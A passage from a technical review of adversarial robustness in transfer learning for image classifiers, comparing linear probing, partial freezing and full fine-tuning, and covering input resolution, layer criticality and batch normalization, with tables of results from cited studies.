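$$g(x)=0.5x+20\max(0,\,x-0.9),$$

and that x is below 0.8 in every pretraining image. Changing x by 0.01 then moves the feature by 0.005. If x is 0.95 in a new kind of image, the same change moves the feature by 0.205, which is 41 times as far. No pretraining image reached the steep part of the curve, even under attack, so training had no reason to flatten it.

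Batch normalization may add to the instability. Its stored averages come from the pretraining images and can be badly wrong for a greyscale picture of a shoe on a black background. Full fine-tuning normally updates these averages. The mismatch could explain part of the large drop in S on Fashion-MNIST, though Nern and colleagues did not test this.

Changes that leave an image's meaning intact can still affect robustness. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 depends on gamma correction, which adjusts the brightness of mid-tones. The effect can persist when the network trains on the adjusted images. So a new dataset can be inherently harder to defend, as well as unfamiliar to the backbone.

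To vary the shift gradually, Nern and colleagues went back to the CIFAR-100 backbone and added noise or zoom blur to CIFAR-100 images. Zoom blur overlays increasingly magnified copies of an image. For each version of the images, they trained a new linear head on the frozen backbone.

| Version of CIFAR-100 | Score S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.835 | 67.3% | 46.8% | 0.70 |
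| Mild noise | 0.892 | 66.5% | 44.5% | 0.67 |
| Strong noise | 0.949 | 63.6% | 40.9% | 0.64 |
| Mild zoom blur | 1.001 | 65.4% | 41.2% | 0.63 |
| Strong zoom blur | 1.195 | 63.9% | 35.5% | 0.56 |

As the images move further from the originals, S rises and the ratio falls. Strong zoom blur lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and robust accuracy by 11, so the features lose stability faster than usefulness. This is the best evidence that the shift itself causes the loss of robustness, because the classes, image size and backbone stay the same.

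However, these changes in S are small. The same paper's main results give this backbone a score of 1.0 on CIFAR-100, not 0.835. That gap is larger than the change caused by strong noise, so small differences in S between separate measurements are not reliable.

### Enlarging small images

CIFAR-10 differs from ImageNet in content and resolution. To see how much resolution matters, Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images by different amounts before training a linear head on the ImageNet backbone.

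| Size after enlargement | Score S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.17 |
| 128×128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 64×64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% | 0.75 |

Halving the width and height more than triples robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 6 points. The linear probe at 128×128 also scores well above the 38.4% that full fine-tuning reached at 256×256. Nern and colleagues did not fine-tune the whole network at the smaller sizes, so full fine-tuning might still do better there. But the CIFAR-10 result that seemed to favor full fine-tuning depends heavily on the image size chosen in preprocessing.

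S was a weak indicator of this. It fell by only a fifth between 256×256 and 128×128, while the average rise in loss under attack fell from 4.14 to 0.90. Nern and colleagues stress that S stays far above its ImageNet value at every size, and conclude that scaling the images cannot remove all of the distribution shift. They are probably right, but enlarging the images less restored most of the robustness lost at 256×256.

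One reason is that a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Going from 32×32 to 256×256 multiplies their number by 64. To a first approximation, an attack with budget ε on the enlarged image raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th value. An attacker who can only change the small image must move all 64 values in a block together (assuming that the enlargement simply repeats pixels). That attack achieves

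$$\varepsilon\sum_{\text{blocks}}\Big|\sum_{i\in\text{block}} g_i\Big|,$$

which can never be larger, because positive and negative gradients within a block cancel. If the gradients in each block were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the second attack would be eight times weaker on average. A budget of 1/255 on the large image would then do about as much damage as 8/255 on the small one. Robust networks tend to have smoother gradients, so the real factor is probably lower. But the same ε can clearly mean different things depending on where the resizing happens.

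Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked systems that use a vision transformer to detect when an image comes from an unfamiliar dataset. With CIFAR images, the systems were harder to fool when the attack changed the original small image than when it changed the enlarged one.

Several studies find more generally that vulnerability rises with resolution. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) predicts that the sum of absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of input values, which would also mean a factor of eight here. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) trained ordinary networks to tell dogs from churches at three image sizes, and vulnerability rose with size even though the number of independent ways the images vary stayed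 nearly constant. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared perturbation in untargeted attacks on a food dataset was less than a fifth as large at a resolution of 400 as at 64.

Higher resolution does not have to make a robust network more vulnerable, though. When the 2018 study trained networks adversarially on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was about the same at every size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) even found that robust ImageNet models were more accurate under attack on larger test images, although a fixed ℓ∞ budget is at least as great a threat at a higher resolution. Larger ImageNet photographs can contain more real detail than smaller ones, unlike enlarged CIFAR-10 images, whose extra pixels are only repeated or interpolated. The most likely problem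 for the frozen backbone is therefore the combination of a powerful attack and high-resolution inputs of a kind that the network never learned to defend.

### Other transfers from ImageNet to CIFAR-10

Hua and colleagues found the opposite order on CIFAR-10, where linear probes on robust ImageNet transformers were more robust at 8/255 than the fully fine-tuned versions. Shafahi and colleagues did not compare the two methods, because they never fully fine-tuned their ImageNet backbone on clean CIFAR-10 images. But their linear head kept 22.66% robust accuracy at 5/255, which is hard to reconcile with 15.8% at 1/255.

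| | Nern and colleagues | Hua and colleagues | Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | WideResNet-50-2 | ViT-B; Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
| Attack | PGD-20 at 1/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 | PGD-20 at 5/255 |
| Network input | 256×256 | Resized to fit the model | 224×224 |
| Learning rate | Starts at 0.001 for both methods | Tuned for each method | Starts at 0.01 for the head |
| Training length | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs for the head |
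| Linear probing, robust accuracy | 15.8% | 19.87%; 21.91% | 22.66% |
| Full fine-tuning, robust accuracy | 38.4% | 9.57%; 0.92% | Not tested |

The studies also differ in which image the attacker changed. Hua and colleagues built the resizing into the model, so their attacker changed the original 32×32 image. Nern and colleagues' reason for using a small budget implies that their attacker changed the enlarged image. Shafahi and colleagues do not make clear which version they attacked.

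The difference in attack budget alone might explain why the two comparisons rank the methods differently. In Hua and colleagues' study, the fully fine-tuned Swin is 8 points more accurate than the linear probe without an attack and 21 points less accurate at 8/255, so the linear probe must overtake it at some budget in between. If that happens above the 1/255 that Nern and colleagues used, full fine-tuning would also have looked better in Hua and colleagues' study at that smaller budget.

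The difference in perturbation budget cannot explain the gap between the linear probes of Nern and Shafahi. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 5/255, so the classifier with 22.66% robust accuracy at 5/255 should have at least that at 1/255, and probably much more. Something else must make the WideResNet probe weaker, such as the backbone, the resizing or the training of the head.

Batch normalization is another possible cause. In their fixed-feature experiments, Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the batch statistics update. Nern and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues used convolutional networks with batch normalization too, but do not specify how they treated the statistics. The transformers Hua and colleagues used normalize each image separately, so they have no stored statistics that could suit one dataset and not another.

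These studies change too many things at once for us to identify the cause. A decisive experiment would adapt several robust ImageNet backbones to CIFAR-10 by linear probing and by full fine-tuning, with the same tuning procedure and training length, and include standard backbones as a control. It would run AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, on both the small and the enlarged image. The easiest first step would be to attack the existing classifiers at all four budgets, which would show where the curves cross without any new training.

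To separate the effects of resolution and content, researchers could shrink Intel Image photographs to 32×32, enlarge them again and repeat the comparison. If linear probing then failed as it did on CIFAR-10, low resolution would be enough to cause the failure. In their 2020 study of clean accuracy, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all of their datasets to 32×32 before enlarging them for the network.

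### Whether clean accuracy predicts robustness

The gap in clean accuracy between linear probing and full fine-tuning is another clue to how well a backbone suits a task. For adversarially trained heads, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.896 between this gap and the gap in robust accuracy. With Swin, adversarial linear probing was 83% more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, but 22% less robust on a dataset of bird species and 29% less robust on CIFAR-100. Stanford Dogs is the closest of the three to the pretraining data, since its photographs come from ImageNet. A head that suits the features can also make later full fine-tuning more robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, starting from an adversarially trained linear head raised the robust accuracy of adversarial full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs by an average of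 23.64 points at 4/255 and 11.70 points at 8/255.

The correlation does not carry over simply to clean heads, whose clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness they will inherit. On CIFAR-10, the clean linear probe with Swin was 8% less accurate than full fine-tuning in relative terms, yet it was far more robust. In Nern and colleagues' results, linear probing with the ImageNet backbone did worst on Fashion-MNIST, where its relative loss of clean accuracy was also greatest. But with the CIFAR-100 backbone, linear probing lost the most clean accuracy, 25%, on CIFAR-10, where it also had its largest advantage in robustness.

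### Measuring sensitivity before choosing a method

The sensitivity score is more useful here because it directly measures how stable the features are. One can take about a thousand unlabelled images from the new task, resize them as the final system will, and use PGD to find the largest feature shift for each. Repeating this on pretraining images with the same budget gives a baseline. With 20 PGD steps, a thousand images require 20,000 forward and backward passes, less than half a training epoch on CIFAR-10.

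The useful measure is the ratio of the score on the new task to the score on the pretraining data. For the CIFAR-100 backbone, this ratio was about 1 on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image and about 2 on Fashion-MNIST, and linear probing kept more robustness on all three. For the ImageNet backbone, it was 2.2 on Intel Image, where the methods tied, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 42 on Fashion-MNIST. A ratio near 1 or 2 is a reason to try linear probing first, and a ratio above 10 is a reason to train with both methods and compare. These six transfers come from one study and include no ratios between 2.2 and 12, so they cannot establish a precise threshold.

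Linear probing can work even when the score is high. With 128×128 inputs, CIFAR-10 still had a score of 12.7, but the linear probe kept 57% robust accuracy, so it makes sense to try smaller input sizes before giving up on a frozen backbone. Linear probing can also fail when the score is low, because a small shift in the features can change the predicted label of an image close to the decision boundary.

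Judging by eye how closely the new images resemble the old ones is a poor way to predict how much robustness will carry over. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust models on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Robustness carried over, but the amount correlated poorly with visual similarity as measured by FID, a standard distance between sets of images.

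Robustness on ImageNet isn't enough to choose how to adapt a backbone either. It may help in choosing between backbones, as *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* recommends, but each backbone has only one ImageNet result, while the linear probes on the WideResNet ranged from 0% to 85.3% robust accuracy across tasks. Choosing the adaptation method requires taking a measurement on the new images and then attacking the finished classifier.

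## Which layers carry the robustness

Many methods between linear probing and full fine-tuning retrain only part of a network, and choosing sensibly among them requires some idea of which layers carry the robustness. Researchers often say the early layers do. This can mean that freezing those layers is enough to keep robustness, that changing them is enough to destroy it, or that they are the layers that need adversarial training.

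Changing a network's first convolution can destroy much of its robustness, even though that layer does not need adversarial training. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) retrained only the first convolution of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on clean images, which cut robust accuracy from 48% to 14%. But when they trained that convolution on clean images first, froze it and trained the later layers adversarially, the network reached almost 48%.

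### Freezing early layers on the same task

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues ran the best-known freezing experiment. They started from adversarially trained wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 17 blocks. They reset the last k blocks to random weights, trained only those blocks on clean images from the same dataset for 20,000 iterations, and attacked the result with PGD-20 at 8/255. The original networks had 45.84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 22.76% on CIFAR-100. Retraining only the last batch normalization block and the linear layer raised both slightly. As k increased further, robustness dropped suddenly.

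This design gives limited evidence about transfer because the resets are harsher than ordinary fine-tuning and the task stays the same. The frozen features therefore already suit the classes. On a new task, freezing too many layers can lower clean accuracy and, as a result, robust accuracy.

Bakiskan and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and reported results for every depth. Their ResNet has a first convolution, four stages of two residual blocks each, and a linear head. They reset the later layers and trained them for 80 epochs, once on clean images and once adversarially. They then attacked the networks with PGD-100 at 8/255.

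| Layers reset and retrained | Clean training: clean / robust | Ratio | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.01% / 48.38% | 0.58 | 48.38% |
| Head | 84.90% / 45.05% | 0.53 | 48.06% |
| Head and last block of stage 4 | 85.21% / 34.49% | 0.40 | 44.79% |
| Head and stage 4 | 86.18% / 29.34% | 0.34 | 45.13% |
| Head and stages 3–4 | 89.51% / 12.47% | 0.14 | 47.25% |
| Head and stages 2–4 | 92.03% / 1.43% | 0.02 | 47.53% |
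| All | 94.53% / 0.00% | 0 | 48.38% |

The last column is a control in which the reset layers were retrained adversarially. Robust accuracy fell by at most 4 points there, so most of the loss in the other columns comes from the clean training, not the reset. Clean training could, however, do more damage from a random start than from pretrained weights. A second network, a VGG with 13 convolutions in a row, shows a similar decline. Its robust accuracy fell from 42.46% to 38.51% when only the head was retrained, to 24.88% when the last seven convolutions were retrained as well, and to 5.50% with the last ten.

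Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that the earliest layers contribute the most to robustness, based largely on the loss under attack. Freezing the first convolution and stage 1 of the ResNet more than halves that loss, from about 44 to 20, compared with the same procedure on a standard network. The network has become less confident in its wrong answers, but its robust accuracy is still only 1.43%. Freezing stage 2 as well adds 11 points of robust accuracy, stage 3 another 17 and stage 4 another 16. Frozen early layers are therefore far from sufficient on their own, even when the task does not change.

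### Partial freezing on a new task

The later layers need to change more in transfer, because they specialize in the old classes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (Davchev, Korres and colleagues, 2019) moved a 56-layer ResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and retrained the last layer, the last 18 layers or the whole network on clean images. *CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) moved a 17-block wide residual network between the same two datasets and varied the number of retrained blocks more finely. Both papers used perturbation budgets of about 8/255, but the first attacked with 7-step PGD and the second with 100-step PGD.

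| Study | Retrained on clean CIFAR-10 images | Clean | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davchev and colleagues | Last layer | 64.9% | 12.0% | 0.18 |
| | Last 18 of 56 layers | 84.6% | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| | All 56 layers | 91.4% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Last 4 of 17 blocks | 83.22% | 25.23% | 0.30 |
| | Last 6 blocks | 86.92% | 25.38% | 0.29 |
| | Last 8 blocks | 90.82% | 18.54% | 0.20 |

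In the first study, retraining 18 layers instead of one raised clean accuracy by 20 points without lowering robust accuracy. When Chen and colleagues retrained more blocks, robust accuracy rose at first, then fell quickly to a negligible level. They attribute the rise to higher clean accuracy. The ratios support this explanation, because between four and six retrained blocks, clean accuracy rose by almost 4 points while the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell slightly. Retraining five layers of Wünsch's seven-layer MNIST network also preserved more robustness than retraining only the last one.

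Linear probing is therefore not always the most robust option between the two extremes. When the new task resembles the old one but a linear probe is inaccurate, retraining roughly the last third of the network can be better on both measures. The right depth probably varies by task. With the last six blocks retrained, Chen and colleagues measured these results on two other datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs):

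| Transfer | Clean | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → GTSRB | 80.40% | 30.25% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 92.83% | 17.64% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 94.86% | 11.52% | 0.12 |
| GTSRB → SVHN | 93.91% | 6.08% | 0.06 |

(The networks that started from CIFAR-100 had 17 blocks and were wider, while the other two had 14, so six blocks is a larger share of the smaller networks.)

Davchev and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, using images perturbed to fool a different, ordinarily trained network. After its last 18 layers were retrained, the robust ResNet classified 81.6% of images correctly under a black-box PGD attack, 3 points below its clean accuracy. A standard ResNet retrained the same way classified 24.6% correctly. Robust early layers seem to block perturbations made for another network well. However, an attacker with access to the retrained robust ResNet's weights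 reduced its accuracy to 12.5%, so the black-box figure greatly overstates its robustness.

### What the retrained layers do to a small shift

A frozen early part limits how far an attacker can move the features that it passes on, but the retrained layers can magnify whatever shift remains. Let Λ_i be the Lipschitz constant of layer i, the most by which that layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. For a network of L layers in a row,

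$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\Lambda_L\,\Lambda_{L-1}\cdots\Lambda_1\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Freezing the first L − k layers fixes their constants, but clean training can increase the constants of the remaining k layers. If eight retrained layers each magnify differences by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.0, the bound becomes about eight times larger.

Chen and colleagues tested this idea by restricting the retrained layers. During fine-tuning, they divided each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, and then multiplied the result by a constant of at most 1. They still trained only on clean images. With eight blocks retrained, this raised robust accuracy from 18.54% to 29.97% and left clean accuracy about the same, at 90.92%. With four blocks, the gain was only 1 point. The frozen part came from the same pretraining in both versions, so much of the robustness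 missing from the unrestricted version must have been lost in the retrained blocks.

The improvement in measured robustness holds whatever the explanation, but the bound on the convolution's weights explains it only partly. Batch normalization rescales the convolution's output, so limiting the weights does not limit the two layers together.

Chen and colleagues also changed the pretraining, adding a penalty on the distance between clean and attacked features at the output of the layers that would later be frozen. Combined with the restriction on the retrained layers, this brought robust accuracy to 28.47% with four blocks retrained, 30.94% with six and 29.34% with eight. The penalty added 2 to 3 points in the first two cases and did not help in the third. It also requires choosing how many blocks to retrain before pretraining, so it doesn't suit anyone who wants to download a robust backbone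 and decide later how much of it to freeze.

### Which layers do the most damage when they change

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find the layers that one can safely retrain. They call it module robust criticality (MRC), where a module is a single layer. Let R(θ) be the network's average loss under attack, and let θ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the weights of layer i. Then

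$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho\|\theta^{(i)}\|}R\big(\theta+\Delta\text{ in layer }i\big)-R(\theta).$$

A layer's module robust criticality (MRC) is the largest rise in adversarial loss that changing that layer alone can cause, if the norm of the change is at most a fraction ρ of the norm of the layer's weights. Fine-tuning only that layer within this limit therefore cannot raise the adversarial loss by more than the layer's MRC. Zhu and colleagues used ρ = 0.1.

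Computing the value exactly would require a new attack on the images after every change to the weights. Zhu and colleagues simplified it as follows:

1. Attack the training images once with PGD-10, using the original network.
2. Freeze every layer except layer i.
3. Change the weights of layer i by gradient ascent to increase the loss on the attacked images, going through the images ten times.
4. Whenever the change exceeds 10% of the layer's size, scale it back to the limit.
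5. Record how much the loss has risen.

Because the attacked images stay fixed, the measured value can be lower than the true MRC, and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

In a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, changing some layers hurt robustness far more than changing others. The worst change to one convolution in stage 2 raised the adversarial loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to a convolution near the end of stage 4 raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to nearly zero.

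Zhu and colleagues then trained only the least critical layer on clean CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. Finally, they mixed the old and new weights,

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{robust}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

and chose the α with the best clean accuracy among those that kept robust accuracy within 0.1 points of the original. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9. They call the whole procedure RiFT. Across three architectures and three datasets, it raised clean accuracy by 0.48 to 2.53 points, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 changed by between −0.02 and +0.10 points.

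The rule for choosing α partly guarantees that robustness survives, since it rejects any mixture that loses more than 0.1 points. The comparison with other layers is more informative:

| Layers trained on clean images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |
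| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Training the least critical layer was the only choice that kept all of the network's robustness, but the differences are small. Training the most critical layer lowered robustness by about 1 point, as did training the whole network. Training the two least critical layers was slightly worse than training all the layers, perhaps because MRC examines each layer with the others held fixed and is a poor guide to the effect of changing two at once. These networks started from their pretrained weights and stayed on the same task, with a small learning rate. Under such mild conditions, the choice of layer matters much less than in the experiments with resets.

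Bakiskan and colleagues took an adversarially trained ResNet with 48.38% robust accuracy, reset one layer at a time, and retrained that layer on clean images with all the others frozen. These resets also give a very different ranking of the layers.

| Position | Robust accuracy after retraining the convolution | After retraining the batch normalization that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 14.09% | 34.92% |
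| Start of stage 1 | 15.99% | 37.63% |
| Start of stage 2 | 15.79% | 41.33% |
| Start of stage 3 | 24.76% | 44.07% |
| Start of stage 4 | 32.56% | 46.09% |
| End of stage 4 | 39.17% | 44.18% |

Retraining the early convolutions reduces robustness the most here, although they are the smallest. In a standard ResNet of this size, the first convolution has well under 0.1% of the weights. Retraining it together with stage 1 on clean images left the network with 89.39% clean accuracy but only 0.21% robust accuracy.

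The convolution that Zhu and colleagues found so critical, the next to last in stage 4, kept 37.14% robust accuracy in this experiment. The two results are compatible because the experiments test different kinds of change. MRC measures the effect of the worst possible change, and a change near the output can directly raise the scores of the wrong classes. That would probably hurt clean accuracy too, so a high MRC doesn't prove that a layer has a special role in robustness. Clean training produces weights that classify clean images well, and in the early layers those weights are apparently much less stable under attack. The resets are closer to the actual risk of fine-tuning on clean data, though they exaggerate how far the weights would move.

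### Which layers need adversarial training

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested which layers need adversarial training. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, froze some and retrained the others from random weights, on either clean or attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a network was robust under PGD-200 only if its early modules had been adversarially trained at some point. Adversarially training only the late modules did not help. In a layer-by-layer test on a ResNet-18, the gains from adversarial training flattened after about the first seven layers.

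The middle of the network mattered more on larger images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the initial modules alone were not enough for robustness, and the next three also had a large effect. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because the later modules contain most of the weights. They also used weaker adversarial training for ImageNet, with one attack step and a budget of 4/255, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the difference.

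Bakiskan and colleagues give numbers for two versions of this experiment. In both, they trained the whole network on clean images, then froze some layers and retrained the rest adversarially. They froze the early layers in one version and the later layers in the other.

| Where the network is split | Early part clean, later part adversarial: clean / robust | Early part adversarial, later part clean: clean / robust |
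|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 84.36% / 47.59% | 48.80% / 0.51% |
| After stage 1 | 83.02% / 43.10% | 16.98% / 13.58% |
| After stage 2 | 72.48% / 17.45% | 51.95% / 29.83% |
| After stage 3 | Training failed | 78.61% / 45.81% |
| Before the head | Training failed | 83.27% / 49.08% |

The results in the middle column complicate the paper's title, because they suggest that the network needs adversarial training in fairly early layers, but not necessarily in the first ones. The network still reaches 43.10% when the first convolution and all of stage 1 are ordinary and everything after them trains adversarially. Performance gets much worse when stage 2 is ordinary too, and if the ordinary layers extend past the start of stage 3, the later layers cannot learn at all.

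Stage 4, at the other end of the network, doesn't need adversarial training either, even though it contains about three-quarters of the weights in a standard ResNet of this size. When stage 4 and the head were trained on clean images, the network had 45.81% robust accuracy and a ratio of 0.58, the same as after adversarial training of every layer.

But the order of training matters. When Bakiskan and colleagues started with robust early stages and then retrained stage 4 and the head on clean images, robust accuracy was 29.34%. The network that reached 45.81% had the same mix of adversarial and clean training, but its early stages were trained last, on adversarial examples, and could adapt to the fixed later layers. In transfer learning, the clean training comes last, so no adversarial training follows to correct the damage. Retraining a layer on clean data may therefore reduce robustness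 even if that layer doesn't need adversarial training.

The transfer results of Davchev and colleagues fit this pattern. Adversarially training the last 18 of 56 layers on CIFAR-10 gave 1.0% robust accuracy with a standard CIFAR-100 backbone and 39.1% with a robust one, close to the 41.3% from adversarially training every layer. The frozen layers accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two backbones, but only because the last 18 layers were also trained adversarially. When those layers were trained on clean images instead, robust accuracy with the robust backbone was 12.5%.

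Other interventions also suggest that early layers are especially important for robustness. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) added adversarial perturbations to hidden layers during training. Perturbing a few shallow layers made a VGG-16 more robust, but extending the perturbations to more layers did not keep helping. *DeepProv* (2025), a method for repairing trained networks, achieved its largest gains in early layers. On average, repairing a single layer gave about 85% of the improvement from repairing all of them. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that robust early layers can guarantee the robustness of the whole network if the rest of the network is sufficiently connected to them. None of these studies involves a new task, where retraining on clean data could break that connection.

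### How a perturbation grows inside the network

A likely reason for the importance of early layers is that perturbations grow as they pass through a network. Bakiskan and colleagues measured this with the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which for layer l is

$$\mathrm{PSR}_l=\frac{\|f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

where f_l(x) is the layer's output for image x. Dividing by the size of the clean output makes layers with different scales easier to compare. In a standard network, the ratio grew much faster than in an adversarially trained one, and the gap between the two widened most quickly in the early layers. By the time the perturbation reaches stage 4 of a standard network, it may be too large for adversarial training of the remaining layers to correct.

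Siddiqui and Breuel also found that in a ResNet-50, the feature distributions of attacked and clean images visibly differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. But a 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports that when an attack changes a ResNet-152's prediction on CIFAR-10, the early and intermediate features still mostly indicate the original class.

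Both findings can be true because features can move enough to look unusual without moving closer to those of another class. The workshop paper's attacks were also designed to change the final prediction, not the output of a classifier attached to an earlier layer. Its attacks on a particular intermediate layer had little effect on classification at the other layers. This suggests that attacks can fool classifiers at many different depths, but usually not all of them at once.

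A single layer's vulnerability is hard to define because later layers can sometimes undo a bad representation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) addresses a problem with an older measure, which is how much an attacker must change two images to give them identical features. Under this measure, a layer that never maps two different images to the same features counts as perfectly robust, however close together it puts them. Most intermediate layers of a convolutional network have more outputs than the image has pixels, so the measure isn't useful for them. Wang and Cullina first project the features onto a random space with fewer dimensions so that such layers can be compared. Their method measures how good a layer's features are for building a robust classifier, but not what happens when the layer is retrained.

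The image-classifier experiments above that trained or froze layers by depth all used convolutional networks, so the exact cutoffs may not apply to vision transformers. Mousavi and colleagues' speech models, mostly transformers, offer some indirect support, since stabilizing only the last layer made them much less robust. But their new classifier could use the outputs of the fragile early layers directly, which an ordinary linear head cannot do.

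### Batch normalization

Freezing a layer's weights does not always freeze what the layer computes. Batch normalization transforms each activation z as

$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=a\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+c}}+b,$$

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gradient descent learns the scale a and the shift b. The mean μ and variance v are running averages, which the software updates from each batch of training images without using gradients.

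Updating the variance v can directly change how far a perturbation moves the features. If an attack moves z by Δ, the output moves by aΔ/√(v + c). If v was 1 on the pretraining images and is 0.25 on the new ones, updating it doubles the effect of the same perturbation, even though a hasn't changed.

Chen and colleagues retrained the last k blocks on clean images and tested both parts of the layer. They either updated or froze the running statistics in the frozen part of the network, and either trained or froze a and b in the retrained part. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

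| Transfer | Neither frozen | Scale and shift frozen | Statistics frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, k = 8 | 91.2 / 14.4 | 90.7 / 17.4 | 90.9 / 14.9 | 90.8 / 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB, k = 6 | 93.0 / 30.2 | 92.1 / 32.2 | 89.3 / 32.2 | 88.9 / 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN, k = 6 | 95.3 / 3.9 | 95.2 / 4.9 | 95.2 / 9.2 | 94.9 / 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN, k = 5 | 93.5 / 4.7 | 93.4 / 5.6 | 92.9 / 12.5 | 92.1 / 14.2 |

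Freezing both gave the highest robust accuracy in every case. On SVHN, it tripled robustness and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and most of the gain came from freezing the statistics. Freezing the statistics made little difference on CIFAR-10, probably because its images are so similar to those in CIFAR-100 that the averages hardly change. The choice is harder on GTSRB, where freezing both raised robust accuracy by 4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4 points.

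On SVHN, which like Fashion-MNIST looks very different from the pretraining images, the old statistics gave better robustness than the new ones. Outdated statistics may therefore not explain the large instability that Nern and colleagues found on Fashion-MNIST. They could still be harmful in other transfers, but updating them is clearly not a safe default. Freezing them everywhere does not work either. Chen and colleagues found that freezing the statistics in the retrained blocks made it hard for training to converge, presumably because the new weights produce activations with different averages.

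Attacks can create a similar mismatch without any transfer. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, found that attacked images shift the inputs to batch normalization, so the stored averages no longer match those inputs. When they used averages from the test batch instead, the extra vulnerability they had traced to batch normalization disappeared. This only works with large batches at test time, so it is impractical as a defense for a system that classifies one image at a time.

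Batch normalization typically holds less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters (Vlaar, 2025, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*). Yet Jiang and colleagues' contrastive backbone lost nearly all its robustness when they switched to normalization parameters from clean images. Normalization can also add some robustness. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adversarially fine-tuned only the batch normalization layers of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and achieved moderate robustness. The same training on top of random convolutions produced no meaningful robustness, so the gain depended on learned features.

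Single normalization layers matter less. When Bakiskan and colleagues reset layers one at a time, retraining the first batch normalization layer on clean images lowered robust accuracy by 13 points, compared with 34 for the first convolution. But the layers they described as "frozen" kept updating their running statistics, because freezing the statistics would have disrupted training. The rest of the network therefore changed slightly even when they retrained only the head on clean images, which may account for some of the 3 points of robustness lost in that case.

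## How the loss grows as the weights are allowed to move

How much full fine-tuning changes a backbone depends on the learning rate, the length of training and any loss term that limits the change. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues varied the strength of such a term. They trained every weight of a robust CIFAR-100 backbone on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty for moving the features from their original values. Weakening the penalty at first raised clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, but weakening it further removed nearly all the robustness.

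### A penalty on changing the features

For each image x with label y, the training loss was

$$L\big(W g(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2,$$

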